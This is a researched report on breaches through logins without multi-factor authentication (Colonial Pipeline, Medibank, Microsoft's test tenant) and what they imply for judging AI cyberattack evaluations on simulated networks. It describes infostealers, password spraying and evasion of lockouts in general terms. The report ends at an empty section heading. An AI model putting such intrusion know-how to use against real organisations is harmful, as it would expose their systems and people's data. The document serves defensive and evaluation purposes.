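# Major breaches through accounts and portals without multi-factor authentication, and what they say about cyber test ranges

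## Password-only logins and test networks without login defences

Multi-factor authentication (MFA) requires users logging in to give a second proof of identity besides a password, such as a code from a phone or a security key. Security agencies have urged organisations to adopt it for years, and many now require it of their staff. Yet several of the largest data breaches of the 2020s began at a password-only login, meaning an account or portal that needs only a username and password.

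Researchers test how well AI systems can carry out cyberattacks by having them attack simulated computer networks, and the systems have begun to succeed. In April 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, in which Anthropic's model took over a simulated corporate network from start to finish in 3 of 10 attempts. Builders of test networks often leave out login defences: MFA, lockout after repeated wrong passwords, rate limits, and restrictions on which network locations people can sign in from.

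An AI's success in breaking through a test network with no MFA anywhere may not carry over to a real hospital or bank whose staff must confirm every login on a phone. How far it does depends partly on how logins work, and partly on whether real organisations protect every login this way.

### What happens at a login

At a password-only login, the user types a username and password. The server runs the password through a one-way mathematical function and opens a session if the result matches the one stored for that account. It usually sends the browser a cookie, a small piece of data that the browser returns with every later request so that the user does not have to type the password again. The server does not verify who typed the password, so a thief who has it gets the same session as the employee would.

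With MFA, the server does not start a session after a correct password until the user also types a one-time code, approves a notification on a phone or touches a hardware key. *Multi-factor authentication*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency NIST, defines the proofs as being of different types: something you know, something you have, or something you are, such as a fingerprint. Two passwords therefore do not qualify. The types must differ so that a thief who copies a password from a computer still needs the user's phone to log in.

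The protection that multi-factor authentication (MFA) gives depends on the second proof of identity. *Implementing Phishing-Resistant MFA* (2022), a fact sheet from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, ranks codes sent by text message or voice call last, because an attacker can persuade a phone company to move the victim's number to another SIM card. Simple approval prompts are vulnerable to "push bombing", in which the attacker sends repeated prompts until the user gives in and accepts one. Codes from an app resist both attacks, but a user can still type one into a fake login page. The fact sheet ranks smart cards highest, along with hardware keys and similar devices that follow the FIDO standard, because they also resist fake login pages. CISA still considers any form of MFA better than none.

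MFA reduces the ways into an account, but even the best second factor protects only the login itself. An attacker who steals the session cookie afterwards can load it into another browser and use the account without passing the check again. *Why stolen credentials continue to work even where MFA is in place*, a TechRadar article by a researcher at the security firm Flare, centres on this risk. Flare has a commercial reason to stress the danger, but government agencies describe the same technique.

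Password-only logins are riskiest on remote-access portals, the internet-facing services through which staff reach internal systems, because anyone on the internet can try to sign in. Common examples are a virtual private network (VPN), which creates an encrypted link into the company network, and a Citrix gateway, which displays office applications on a distant computer. An intruder who signs in has gained initial access, meaning entry to the organisation's systems. Moving from that first system to others inside the network is called lateral movement.

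### How attackers come to hold valid passwords

Much of the supply of stolen passwords comes from infostealers, malware that copies saved passwords and session data from a computer. Australia's national cyber security centre, ASD's ACSC (2024), describes a trade in which developers rent out the malware for a monthly fee and distributors spread it through pirated software, malicious advertisements and phishing messages, mostly without caring whom they infect. The malware sends back each victim's data in a bundle called a log, which sellers offer on Telegram and dark-web markets. Initial access brokers buy logs, check which passwords still work and auction the ones that open corporate networks.

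ASD's ACSC illustrates the trade in stolen passwords with a composite case drawn from several Australian incidents. An employee, "Alice", installed what she thought was the text editor Notepad++ on her personal laptop. It was an infostealer, and it copied the work password saved in her browser without ever touching her employer's computers. A criminal, "Bob", bought the password in a batch of logs. The employer had not set up MFA on the services he accessed, so he needed only the password to log in. He moved through the network, copied sensitive data for extortion and then encrypted the company's databases.

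Infecting a computer can take little skill. FBI and CISA's *Threat Actors Deploy LummaC2 Malware to Exfiltrate Sensitive Data from Organizations* (2025) describes a fake "prove you are human" test that instructs visitors to open the Windows command box, paste in text and press enter, which runs the malicious code. Criminal forums carried more than 21,000 listings of logs from the LummaC2 infostealer between April and June 2024, about 72% more than a year before.

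Estimates of how many credentials have been stolen come largely from firms that sell protection against such theft. *The Infostealer Epidemic*, by one such firm, KELA, reports 4.3 million infected machines and 330 million stolen credentials in 2024, or roughly 77 per machine. Almost 40% of the infected machines in its data held logins for sensitive corporate systems such as email or remote desktops. Police seizures suggest a similar scale. The Hacker News' *Amadey and StealC Malware Network Disrupted, 27M Stolen Credentials Recovered* (2026) reports 27 million from a single operation. Stolen passwords also don't expire on their own, and the security company Sophos describes an extortion campaign in which some of the credentials were four years old.

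Brokers sell access to organisations at low prices. In Verizon's *2026 DBIR* (2026), the telecoms company's annual study of data breaches, they typically asked about $700 for access through an ordinary account and $1,300 for an administrator's. VPN access made up 44% of the connection types on offer. Verizon also looked for leaked credentials among organisations that ransomware gangs had named as victims. It found none within the year for 27% of them, and of the rest, half had a leak in the 95 days before the gang named them. This timing is weak evidence that the leaks led to the attacks, though they may well have. Small organisations in the same data had a median of seven leaks a year, and seven evenly spaced leaks would put at least one in any 95-day period, whether or not an attack followed.

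Attackers also get work passwords from other sites where employees have reused them. For example, an employee signs up to a hobby forum with a work email address and the office password, thieves copy the forum's user database, and somebody tries the same pair on the employer's portal. According to SpyCloud, another seller of credential monitoring, 4 in 10 corporate users had reused a password that was already exposed. SpyCloud also quotes a much lower figure from Verizon, 6% of accounts in Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing staff accounts. The gap is less surprising given that SpyCloud works from passwords already in criminal hands, while Verizon's figure counts accounts in company directories.

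Attackers can also guess passwords. Trying thousands on one account soon triggers a lockout, so they try one or a few likely passwords, such as "Password01", on many accounts, a method called password spraying. MITRE ATT&CK's *Brute Force* (2020), an entry in a widely used catalogue of attack techniques, reports that the hacking group APT28 made about four attempts an hour on each account for days or weeks. Attackers in another campaign limited themselves to a single attempt in 24 hours. Lockout rules do little against guessing this slow, but MFA is much more effective because a correct password no longer opens the account on its own.

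### Why organisations that require MFA still have logins without it

A company can truthfully say that it requires MFA while some of its accounts still need only a password. If MFA covers 99% of an organisation's 10,000 accounts, an intruder needs the password to just one of the remaining 100 to log in.

Some exceptions are technical, because old software may not support MFA and its vendor may no longer maintain it. CISA advises organisations to list such systems and then upgrade them, replace them or connect them to a central login that supports MFA. These changes cost money and can break things people depend on, so organisations often put them off for another year. Rollouts also take time. CISA notes that it may be impractical to train and enrol all staff in phishing-resistant MFA at once, and that managers may fear resistance from users.

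Other exceptions arise when one company buys another. The buyer inherits portals and staff accounts, and its policy is mostly not enforced on them until engineers have merged the two login systems. The Citrix portal through which intruders entered Change Healthcare in 2024 belonged to a recently acquired business. Test accounts can also be exceptions. An engineer creates one for a trial, outside the usual process and with a simple password, and nobody remembers to delete it afterwards.

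A service account is used by a program, such as a nightly backup job, that cannot approve a login prompt on a phone. Administrators therefore exempt the account from multi-factor authentication, and should compensate by restricting which machines can use it. Otherwise, anyone who learns the password can sign in from anywhere.

Contractors work on equipment that the client does not manage, and may use accounts that the client's staff rarely review. CISA tells US government bodies to write MFA into their access agreements with vendors and contractors, since a policy for employees may not bind outsiders. Suppliers' own systems are often no better protected. Only 23% of the third-party organisations in Verizon's data had fully fixed missing or badly secured MFA on their cloud accounts. They resolved half of all such findings within a month, so the problem is the other half. With cloud services,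 it also matters who has to switch MFA on, as it did in the 2024 thefts from customers of the data company Snowflake.

### Flags, ranges and where the attacker starts

The simplest hacking test is a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the player connects to a vulnerable server, looks for a hidden string of text called the flag, and scores by submitting it (Ghanem, 2025, *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*). Grading is easy because a computer only has to compare two strings. Ghanem, who works on AISI's tests, considers the format a poor model of a real attack because the typical exercise has a handful of Linux machines that can all reach one another, few false trails and no monitoring to evade.

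A cyber range is a simulated network on which human or AI attackers train or take tests. It may contain several operating systems, firewalls between its parts, and documents on one machine that reveal useful information about another. The attacker has to explore, abandon approaches that fail, and combine weaknesses found in different places. *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025), a collection of tests for AI hacking agents, uses ranges to test these abilities and lists lateral movement (moving from one machine to another) among the skills they require.

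Some ranges start the attacker outside the network, so it must find a way in, perhaps through a portal. Others give it a foothold inside, such as control of one office computer. Ghanem said in February 2025 that AISI's ranges "assume that you've just got initial access", because there are many ways to get it and the institute wanted to know what a model could do next.

A range can therefore lack login defences in two ways that are easy to confuse. If the attacker starts inside the network, the test doesn't measure the outer login at all. A range may also include logins, at its edge or between its internal machines, but require only a password for each. The result then depends on how easily the attacker can get past those logins.

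### Three readings of a success

The chance of a successful attack is the chance of initial access multiplied by the chance of reaching the goal from there:

P(success) = P(access) × P(goal | access)

A range that starts the attacker inside the network measures only the chance of reaching the goal from there, so the result is the same however hard it would be to get in. Suppose a model reaches the goal in 30% of attempts from a foothold. If it would get past a certain company's outer login one time in a hundred, its overall chance against that company is 0.3%. If it already has a password that opens the portal, its chance is 30%.

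On one reading, the range overstates what an attacker can do, because the organisations people worry about have MFA on their portals and an AI that never faced it has skipped the hardest part. This is close to a broader complaint that tests leave out defences. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* calls for tests that include active defenders, meaning people or programs that watch the network and act against an intruder during the attack, and AISI acknowledges that their absence makes its own ranges easier than many real networks. But watching a network and guarding its logins are separate defences, and a company may have either without the other. Breach records are also skewed evidence for judging this reading, because attacks that MFA blocks seldom appear in court filings.

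Another reading is that the range accurately represents some organisations, whose portals require only a password. AISI limits its conclusion about Mythos Preview to small, weakly defended networks to which the attacker already has access. Judging how far that conclusion extends requires knowing what login defences intruders faced in real cases and how common password-only logins are.

On the remaining reading the range understates exposure, the share of organisations with at least one way in that an attacker could use now. A test gives the AI one network and asks whether it gets through. Criminals can try thousands of organisations and keep whichever ones open. Europol's *Steal, Deal and Repeat* (2025) describes data thieves and access brokers in these terms, as opportunists who target victims "en masse". If a share p of organisations has a login that the attacker can open, and the attacker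 tries n of them at random, the chance of getting into at least one is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is one in a thousand, a figure chosen only for illustration, 1,000 tries give a 63% chance of at least one success and 5,000 give more than 99%. The formula treats each organisation as independent of the others, which is not quite right when many share a supplier or a piece of software. It also applies only to an attacker who will accept any victim, not to a spy who needs the files of one particular ministry and has to get past that ministry's login.

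## The disused VPN account at Colonial Pipeline, 2021

Colonial Pipeline moves petrol, diesel and jet fuel from refineries on the US Gulf Coast to New York Harbor through about 5,500 miles of pipe. It supplies nearly half the fuel used on the East Coast. In 2021 its staff normally confirmed remote logins with a code from an RSA token, a small device that displays a new code every minute or so. One old VPN profile did not require the code. An intruder signed in through it in April, and on 7 May the company shut down the entire pipeline.

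Most of the public evidence comes from two congressional hearings a month later. Colonial's chief executive, Joseph Blount, testified under oath to senators on 8 June. The Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs published that hearing as *Threats to Critical Infrastructure* (2022). The next day he appeared before a House committee with Charles Carmakal of Mandiant, the security firm investigating the breach. Blount had his company's reputation to defend and Mandiant was working for Colonial, but both men acknowledged that the VPN account lacked a second factor. The investigation was still under way, so some of what they said was provisional.

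### From the first login to the ransom

Mandiant had found no trace of the intruder from before 29 April. Carmakal (2021) said in *Prepared Statement* that the intruder used an employee's username and password to log in to a VPN appliance, the machine that receives remote connections. The login went through a "legacy VPN profile", an old set of connection settings. Colonial had not intended the profile to be in use, Blount (2021) said in *Testimony of Joseph Blount*. Carmakal said in an interview published by Governing that the account was also no longer in use, but it still gave access to the company's network.

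Blount told senators that the password was complicated and not "a 'Colonial 123' type password". Carmakal told the House committee that it was relatively complex in its length, special characters and mix of upper and lower case. He also said that someone had used it on a different website at some point, according to TechTarget's *Mandiant Compromised Colonial Pipeline password was reused*. The password had also turned up in a batch of leaked passwords on the dark web.

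The intruders copied data before locking any computers. Senator Gary Peters, who chaired the Senate hearing, said they stole nearly 100 gigabytes in two hours. Blount said the files came from a shared drive and so contained many kinds of material, and that the data was "retrieved very quickly". Stealing files first gives extortionists a second threat, because a victim that can restore its systems from backups may still pay to keep the files private.

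DarkSide, the group behind the attack, ran its ransomware as a service. Partners broke into organisations, stole data and encrypted computers with DarkSide's software, then shared the profits with the group. Colonial discovered the attack just before 5 a.m. on 7 May, eight days after the first known login, when an employee found a ransom note on a computer in the business network. The employee told the control centre's operations supervisor, who ordered the pipeline shut down. Staff began closing it at about 5:55 and had confirmed by 6:10 that all of it was shut.

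Blount decided that evening to negotiate. He told senators he knew that the FBI discourages ransom payments. The next day, a negotiator paid 75 bitcoin, then worth about $4.4 million, on Colonial's behalf. The company had backups that later proved sound, but on 7 May nobody knew whether the intruders had corrupted them. Blount bought the decryption key to have another way of restoring the systems. The key worked imperfectly, and in the week of the hearings Colonial was still restoring seven finance systems it had lost on 7 May.

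Colonial began restarting the pipeline on the evening of 12 May. On 7 June the Department of Justice announced that it had recovered 63.7 of the 75 bitcoin, or about 85%.

### What investigators could not establish

Mandiant established which profile the intruder used, whose credentials opened it and that it required no passcode, but had not determined how the intruder obtained those credentials. Blount listed this as an open question in his written testimony, and Carmakal said investigators might never know for certain.

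The password's presence in the leaked batch suggests that the intruder took advantage of password reuse. The evidence that the password was reused is fairly strong, since a complex password is unlikely to appear in a leak by coincidence. But the intruder could still have obtained it through a phishing page or an infostealer. Carmakal told the House committee that nobody knew how the intruder had obtained the username, though many companies build usernames from staff names, which makes them easy to guess.

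The date of entry is also uncertain. Mandiant described its evidence from 29 April as the earliest it had identified "to date", so the intruder may have got in sooner. News reports do little to settle these questions. Fox Business' *Breached account led to Colonial Pipeline shutdown, cybersecurity firm says* and CRN's *Colonial Pipeline Hacked Via Inactive Account Without MFA* both rely on Carmakal, though Fox Business also confirmed the story with the company.

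### Why a complex password did not help

Complexity protects a password against guessing. A random 12-character password drawn from the 94 symbols on a standard keyboard is one of

94¹² ≈ 5 × 10²³

possibilities, far too many to try at a login page. Someone who already has a copy needs only one attempt, however long the password is. Lockout and rate limits do not help either, because both respond to repeated failures and a correct password produces none.

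A complex password can still help after a site leaks if the site stored passwords only as one-way hashes, because thieves would have to guess the password, and guessing a complex one takes much longer. Complexity would make no difference if the site stored passwords as plain text or if the employee typed the password into a fake page.

Requiring a one-time code would probably have stopped this login. Attackers can trick users into giving up codes, but a disused account may have no user to trick.

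### Why nobody noticed the account

Dormant accounts tend to escape MFA rollouts. Administrators commonly switch on the requirement for a group of users or a connection profile, and employees enrol a phone or token the next time they sign in. Nobody signs in to a dormant account, so nobody enrols a device or calls the help desk to complain that the account has stopped working. Similarly, if a company moves its staff to a new VPN profile with MFA but leaves the old one running, the old one still accepts passwords alone. Colonial may have done something like this, though Blount did not explain how the profile had survived.

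He did say that the company "could not see" the legacy VPN, and that it had not shown up in penetration tests, in which hired specialists try to break in. Testers work within an agreed scope and a limited time, so they can easily miss a system that nobody has listed.

Misuse of a dormant account is also harder to notice. An employee alerted to a login from an unfamiliar place may report it, but the former user of an abandoned account may never see the alert. In principle such an account should be the easiest kind to monitor, since any login is suspicious. But administrators can monitor it only if they know it exists, and in that case they could simply delete it.

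Senators asked whether an outside review would have caught the problem. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which oversees pipeline security, had offered Colonial a voluntary cybersecurity review. The company had postponed it, which Blount attributed to the pandemic and an office move. He thought the review would probably not have found the old VPN, because it is a questionnaire and the reviewers do not go into the system. His answer was convenient but plausible, since a company that has forgotten a login can't report it in a questionnaire.

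Blount also said that, from working with Mandiant, Colonial knew such leftovers were "not an unusual issue for companies". His claim is second-hand, and he gave no figure. If it is right, asking companies whether they use MFA for remote access will understate their exposure, because Colonial could have answered yes. Someone building a test network from Colonial's normal practice would have put MFA on the VPN, and an AI attacker might have failed at that step, which the real intruder did not face. Researchers have since built simulated networks modelled on this breach.

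### Why the pipeline stopped

Pipeline companies use information technology (IT) for email, finance and other office work, and operational technology (OT) to monitor and control physical equipment such as pumps and valves. They usually put barriers between the two so that an intruder in the IT network cannot reach the equipment.

The ransomware encrypted Colonial's IT systems. By the June hearings, Mandiant had found no evidence that the intruders had entered the OT network, and Blount said that DarkSide did not typically do so. But on the morning of 7 May, the company did not know where the attack had started or how far it had spread, so it shut the pipeline to keep the malware out of the control systems, if it was not already there. A U.S. House of Representatives document (2021) describes Colonial's worst-case scenario, in which the attackers gained physical control of the pipeline. Blount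 told senators that even a "one percent chance" of a compromised OT system justified the shutdown.

Colonial stopped the pipeline for fear that the malware would spread, but it stayed shut for days partly because managers concluded that restoring the IT systems needed for a restart would be quicker than running every line by hand. Colonial had some local lines running manually within hours, but many of the workers who had once run pipelines that way had retired or were about to. Employees also drove more than 29,000 miles along the route to check for physical damage, since at first they could not be sure that the attack was only digital.

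Drivers began panic-buying, and Senator Josh Hawley put the number of filling stations without fuel at nearly 16,000. As far as Mandiant could tell, the intruders caused this without touching any pumps or valves. A test that counted an attack as successful only when the attacker took control of the machinery would have scored this one as a failure.

### The federal pipeline directives

Before the attack, TSA mostly relied on pipeline companies to follow its cybersecurity advice voluntarily. It issued its first mandatory directive on 27 May 2021, less than three weeks after the shutdown. The directive required operators of critical pipelines to report cybersecurity incidents to CISA and appoint a coordinator whom officials could reach at any hour, according to a notice in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal. A second directive, issued on 19 July, required specific protective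 measures and a plan for responding to attacks, according to a separate Federal Register notice.

The second directive now covers MFA. TSA (2022) rewrote it around "performance-based measures", which set a result and leave operators some choice in how to achieve it. Each operator writes a plan, TSA approves it, and inspectors check whether the operator follows it.

TSA's *SD Pipeline-2021-02E* (2024), a later version, requires operators to use either MFA or other controls that supplement passwords and reduce the risk by a comparable amount. If they do not use MFA on certain control-room workstations, they must specify what they do instead. One practical argument for this flexibility is that a control-room operator dealing with an emergency may not have time to look for a phone.

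The requirements apply only to "Critical Cyber Systems", meaning IT or OT systems whose compromise could disrupt operations. Each company draws up its own list of these systems, though TSA can add to it. This is a weakness in a case like Colonial's, because a company will not list a VPN it has forgotten. The access rules also do not mention dormant accounts by name. They do require a schedule for password resets, which could make an old leaked password useless if the company applied the schedule to every account.

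Other parts of the directive might uncover a forgotten login. Operators must review their network design at least every two years, including a check of traffic and system logs, and their testing programme must include methods such as penetration tests. Examining live traffic is more likely to find an unknown VPN than a questionnaire is, although Colonial's own penetration tests had missed one. The directive also requires barriers between IT and OT, so that a problem in the office network need not interrupt the fuel supply.

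TSA issued these rules under a power that lets it skip public consultation when security requires immediate action. The 2024 version was due to expire after a year, and TSA replaced it early. Dragos' *TSA Security Directive Pipeline-2021-02F* (2025), a summary by a security firm that Colonial hired after the attack, dates the new version to 3 May 2025 and lists access control among the measures it retains. In 2024, TSA said it intended to turn the requirements into a more permanent regulation through the normal process. It was still relying on the directives in January 2026, when it issued a notice seeking approval for the paperwork needed to continue the mandatory requirements.

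## The contractor's password at Medibank, 2022

Medibank is one of Australia's largest private health insurers. In August 2022 an intruder signed in to its VPN with the username and password of a contractor's employee. By mid-October the intruder had copied personal data on about 9.7 million current and former customers. Medibank's staff and contractors relied on the VPN for remote access, unlike the VPN profile used to break into Colonial, which that company had forgotten. Auditors had allegedly warned Medibank about missing MFA, and its security software allegedly raised alerts while the intruder was inside.

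The most detailed account comes from the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), the country's privacy regulator, which sued Medibank in the Federal Court on 5 June 2024. The OAIC's *Concise Statement* (2024) summarises its claim in 15 pages. No court has ruled on the claim, so its contents are allegations, though Medibank has admitted some of the same facts in a separate shareholder case. The public copy omits the names of the malware, the contractor and the security software, and the list of Medibank's specific failings.

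### From a browser to the customer database

According to the OAIC, the contractor's employee, who worked on Medibank's IT service desk, saved his Medibank passwords to his personal browser profile on his work computer. When he signed in to that profile on his own computer, the browser copied the passwords there, and malware stole them on about 7 August.

One of the stolen accounts was an administrator account that had access to "most (if not all)" of Medibank's systems, including jump boxes, the servers through which administrators connect to sensitive databases. The OAIC argues that Medibank should have limited each account to what its user's job required, although a service desk does need some broad powers.

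The intruder allegedly tested the administrator account on Medibank's mail server on 12 August and first logged in to the VPN on about 23 August. Changing the password in the 16 days after the theft would have made the stolen one useless, but nobody at Medibank is said to have known of the theft. The OAIC leaves open whether the same person stole and used the passwords.

Once inside, the intruder allegedly ran a malicious script and, two days later, obtained further credentials. The systems the intruder opened included Confluence, an internal reference site where staff had described the structure of the customer database, MARS. The intruder then reached MARS. Some cyber ranges include clues similar to the Confluence descriptions.

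The OAIC alleges that about 520 gigabytes left the network between 25 August and 13 October. That averages roughly 10 gigabytes a day, far slower than the theft at Colonial. The files included names, birth dates, addresses, passport numbers and records of diagnoses and treatment. About 480,000 customers had health claims data stolen, according to *Medibank Shareholder Class Action*, a page that cites Medibank's announcements and is published by Phi Finney McDonald, one of the shareholders' law firms.

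Medibank received a ransom demand on 19 October, and between 9 November and 1 December someone published stolen data on the dark web. In January 2024, Australia imposed sanctions on a Russian man, Aleksandr Ermakov, for his role in the attack, according to AAP's *Medibank loses bid to stop information commission probe*.

### "Or" instead of "and" in the VPN settings

Medibank's *Defence* (2023), its reply to the shareholders, explains how a password alone could open the VPN. The product, GlobalProtect from Palo Alto Networks, could check a username and password as well as a digital certificate, a file that identifies a device as one the company trusts. One setting determined whether users needed both or only one. Medibank admits that from about 12 March 2021 to 15 October 2022 it had this setting on "or" when it should have been on "and".

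The "or" setting is weaker than an ordinary password-only login, because it gives an attacker a second way in. If the chance of stealing a working password is *a*, the chance of stealing a certificate is *b*, and the two are independent, the chance of getting in is

both required: *ab*

either accepted: *a* + *b* − *ab*

For illustration, assume both chances are 10%. The attacker then has a 1% chance of getting in if the login requires both credentials, 10% if it accepts only the password, and 19% if it accepts either.

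The correct setting would probably have stopped this login, because the malware took the passwords from a personal computer, which had no obvious reason to hold a Medibank certificate.

Staff were unlikely to notice the mistake, since an employee with a company laptop and a valid password could log in under either setting. Somebody had to read the configuration or try to log in from a computer without the certificate to find it. The OAIC argues that Medibank should have tested its VPN's MFA every year and after any change that might affect it. Unlike Colonial, Medibank knew about its VPN and could have asked testers to check it.

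### What auditors had allegedly told Medibank

The OAIC alleges that Medibank had known of serious deficiencies in its security since at least March 2021. Two of the reports it cites concern MFA. In June 2020, the IT company Datacom assessed Active Directory, which Medibank used to manage its user accounts. Datacom allegedly found that MFA was not switched on for either privileged or ordinary users, and called this a "critical" defect. It delivered the report almost 26 months before the intruder's first VPN login.

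In August 2021, a year before the breach, the accounting firm KPMG allegedly found that privileged users could reach some systems, backend portals and servers without MFA.

Neither report, as the OAIC describes it, mentions the VPN. Datacom's predates the admitted misconfiguration by more than eight months, so it could not have warned about that setting. The reports are stronger evidence that Medibank was slow to adopt MFA than that it knew its VPN could be accessed with only a password. They still matter to the case because the intruder allegedly used stolen credentials to move between internal systems, and MFA on the servers leading to the customer database could have been a second obstacle.

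Other alleged warnings concerned contractors and unfinished work. In May 2020, KPMG advised Medibank to improve how it assessed the security of outside companies that managed its information. According to an internal presentation from February 2022, staff had in 2020 prepared security controls and a process for reviewing them, but Medibank had never implemented them.

The second-to-last report, an internal audit in July 2022, recommended monitoring failed MFA attempts. This would not have exposed the intruder, because the VPN did not require a second factor. The last report, from PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) on about 31 August, identified weaknesses in the testing of contractors' security controls. By then, according to the OAIC's chronology, the intruder had been inside for eight days.

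### Alerts that nobody acted on

Medibank ran endpoint detection and response (EDR) software, which monitors individual computers and raises an alert when activity looks like an attack. The OAIC alleges that the software generated several alerts about the intruder on about 24 and 25 August, within two days of the first VPN login. The alerts went to a Medibank IT security operations email address, but the OAIC alleges that neither Medibank nor its service provider "appropriately triaged or escalated" them.

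The OAIC dates the start of the data theft to about 25 August. If that is right, a quick response to the first alerts could have prevented most or perhaps all of the theft, even though the intruder had already logged in. The software allegedly raised more alerts over the following weeks, which also got no quick response. iTnews' *Medibank allegedly missed EDR alerts before data breach* pointed out that these details went beyond what Medibank had disclosed about the breach.

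On 11 October, 48 days after the first alerts, Medibank's security team acted on an alert about changes to files needed to exploit ProxyNotShell, a weakness in Microsoft's Exchange mail server. Medibank called in an outside response firm the same day. The Federal Court later recorded that Medibank activated its crisis procedures on 12 October. But it allegedly did not know that customer data had been taken until at least 16 October, when an analyst at the response firm noticed suspicious volumes of data leaving the network.

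The public allegations do not explain why Medibank acted on this alert and not on the earlier ones. They also do not state how many alerts its staff received, which matters because a few real warnings are easy to miss among thousands of false ones. The OAIC's list of reasonable precautions suggests where it thinks the process failed. The list includes reviewing every EDR alert, having written rules for escalating suspicious ones, having someone else check the reviewers' work, and setting automatic alerts for unusually large data transfers.

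Staffing may have contributed. The OAIC says Medibank had 13 full-time security staff and allocated A$1 million to cybersecurity in the 2022 financial year, when its revenue was about A$7.1 billion. That budget is about A$77,000 for each of the 13, so it probably excludes at least some of their pay.

More alerts do not necessarily make a response more likely. If staff had an independent 20% chance of acting on each alert, ten alerts would give an 89% chance that they acted on at least one. But if all the alerts go to a mailbox that nobody checks properly, the tenth is as likely to go unread as the first. The intruder at Medibank allegedly set off alerts for weeks without anyone intervening. A test range without active defenders may therefore be more like some well-equipped companies than their lists of security products suggest.

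FIIG Securities, an Australian fixed-income investment firm, had a similar combination of weaknesses. In 2026 the Federal Court ordered it to pay A$2.5 million over failings that preceded a 2023 breach, in which intruders stole 385 gigabytes of data. FIIG did not require MFA for remote access and had no qualified IT staff monitoring threat alerts, according to IDM Magazine's *FIIG Hit with $2.5m Cyber Security Penalty*. The firm admitted that adequate measures would have let it detect and respond to the attack earlier.

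### Medibank's defence

On the day the OAIC sued, Medibank announced that it intended to defend the case. It had already given its most detailed public answer to shareholders who allege that it misled the market about its security. In that answer, Medibank admits that an unauthorised person used a contractor's stolen credentials to get through the misconfigured VPN. It says that, apart from this one fault, it had MFA for everyone with access to its network.

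That is hard to reconcile with KPMG's alleged finding of August 2021. Both could be true if Medibank means that users passed MFA when they entered the network, while KPMG was describing systems inside it that required no further proof of identity. The OAIC argues that Medibank needed MFA at both points.

Medibank also denies knowing about the alleged deficiencies. It describes technology reports to its risk committee twice a year, annual internal audits and the independent review by PwC. It says that neither its audit committee nor its risk committee had learned of the VPN fault from any of these "by the beginning of the Relevant Period". The shareholders' claim covers shares bought from 1 July 2019, some 20 months before the fault existed, so this statement proves little about what the committees knew in 2022.

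The same pleading lists an August 2021 internal audit of information security among the reports that both committees received. This is probably the KPMG audit that the OAIC cites. If so, the committees had received a report that some internal systems lacked MFA a year before the breach, although they may well have known nothing about the VPN.

Australian privacy law required Medibank to take reasonable steps to protect personal information, not to prevent every breach. In the FIIG case, decided under financial services law, the court held that adequate security does not mean immunity from attack, according to Mondaq's *Australian Securities And Investments Commission v FIIG Securities Limited*. Medibank could similarly argue that one wrong setting does not make a whole security programme unreasonable, but nobody found the error for 19 months, which would count against that argument.

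Medibank is unlikely to avoid liability just by blaming contractors. The stolen password belonged to a contractor's employee, and a service provider allegedly shared responsibility for the alerts. But according to the law firm MinterEllison's *Landmark decision*, a 2025 judgment against Australian Clinical Labs under the same privacy principle indicates that companies cannot escape liability merely by relying on outside providers.

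### Where the cases stand in late 2026

The OAIC's case is still before the Federal Court. Medibank's *Financial results for year ended 30 June 2026* (2026), published in August, describes the regulatory investigations and litigation as ongoing. A separate class action by customers is due to go to trial in the same court in October 2027, for at least four weeks, according to *Medibank data-breach trial in Australia set for October 2027* (Maguire, 2026). The parties must complete mediation by 27 February 2027, and if they settle, the court may make no findings in that case. Medibank is still defending the shareholders' action in the Supreme Court of Victoria.

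The customers' lawyers may soon get better evidence from three reports that Medibank commissioned from Deloitte after the breach, including an analysis of the root cause. Medibank argued that legal privilege allowed it to withhold them, but a judge rejected the claim because Medibank had not shown that it commissioned them mainly to obtain legal advice. In March 2026, three appeal judges refused Medibank permission to appeal in *Medibank Private Limited v McClure* (Wigney, Lee and Hespe, 2026). The reports could show how the VPN setting came to be wrong and why nobody acted on the early alerts.

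The maximum penalty in the OAIC's case depends on how the court counts contraventions. Each carries a maximum of A$2.22 million, and the OAIC proposes several ways of counting them. Counting one for each of the 9.7 million people affected would give a ceiling of about A$21.5 trillion, which has no practical meaning. Counting a single contravention covering everyone would cap the penalty at A$2.22 million, less than FIIG paid over a breach affecting 18,000 clients.

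Since July 2023, the financial regulator APRA has required Medibank to hold an extra A$250 million in capital because of the breach. That requirement was still in force on 30 June 2026. Medibank also spent A$34.9 million in its latest financial year on security improvements, legal fees and other expenses arising from the attack.

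## The old test account at Microsoft, 2023 to 2024

In late November 2023, hackers working for Russian intelligence began guessing passwords at Microsoft and got into an old test account that did not require MFA. By the time Microsoft noticed, on 12 January 2024, they had copied emails from its senior executives. Unlike the intruders at Colonial and Medibank, who already had a working password, this group had to guess one. The account belonged to a system that Microsoft classed as non-production, meaning that it was not used for the company's real work.

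Microsoft calls the group Midnight Blizzard. Other security companies call it APT29 or Cozy Bear, and the US and UK governments identify it as the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service. The group also carried out the SolarWinds attack of 2020 (House Homeland Security Committee, 2024), hiding malicious code in updates to widely used network software. It spies mainly on governments, diplomats, non-governmental organisations and IT companies, and it can spend months on a single target.

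Nearly all the public evidence about the break-in comes from Microsoft, which had a reputation to protect. US agencies acted on the company's description of events and largely repeated it.

### How the group guessed a password

The account was in a separate "tenant", a space in Microsoft's cloud where an organisation has its own users, applications and security settings. A company can have many tenants, and engineers often create one to test software without risking the tenant that staff use every day. Settings do not carry over automatically, so a rule requiring MFA in the main tenant does not apply to logins to a test tenant.

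On 25 January, Microsoft (2024) published technical details of a password-spraying attack on a "legacy, non-production test tenant account". Midnight Blizzard made few attempts on a limited number of accounts, to avoid lockouts and alerts. Microsoft did not publish the numbers, but one guess a day on each of 20 accounts, for example, would add up to 600 guesses in 30 days.

The group also sent its traffic through residential proxies, which are home internet connections that ordinary people use too. Blocking an internet address after repeated failed logins does little when the guesses come from many households. Microsoft considered lists of known bad addresses inadequate because the group changed addresses so quickly.

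Such logins can still look unusual for a particular user, and Microsoft sells software that raises an alert when they do. But the company said that under its current rules a tenant like this one would have both MFA and "our active protections" enabled, which implies that the old tenant lacked at least some of them.

Password spraying is easy to automate, and attackers did so on a large scale in 2026. In a test network without lockout or rate limits, an AI can try thousands of passwords in minutes, which makes its task easier than Midnight Blizzard's. But the group could spread its guesses over as long as it liked, while an AI may have only a few hours to finish a test.

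### From the test tenant to executives' email

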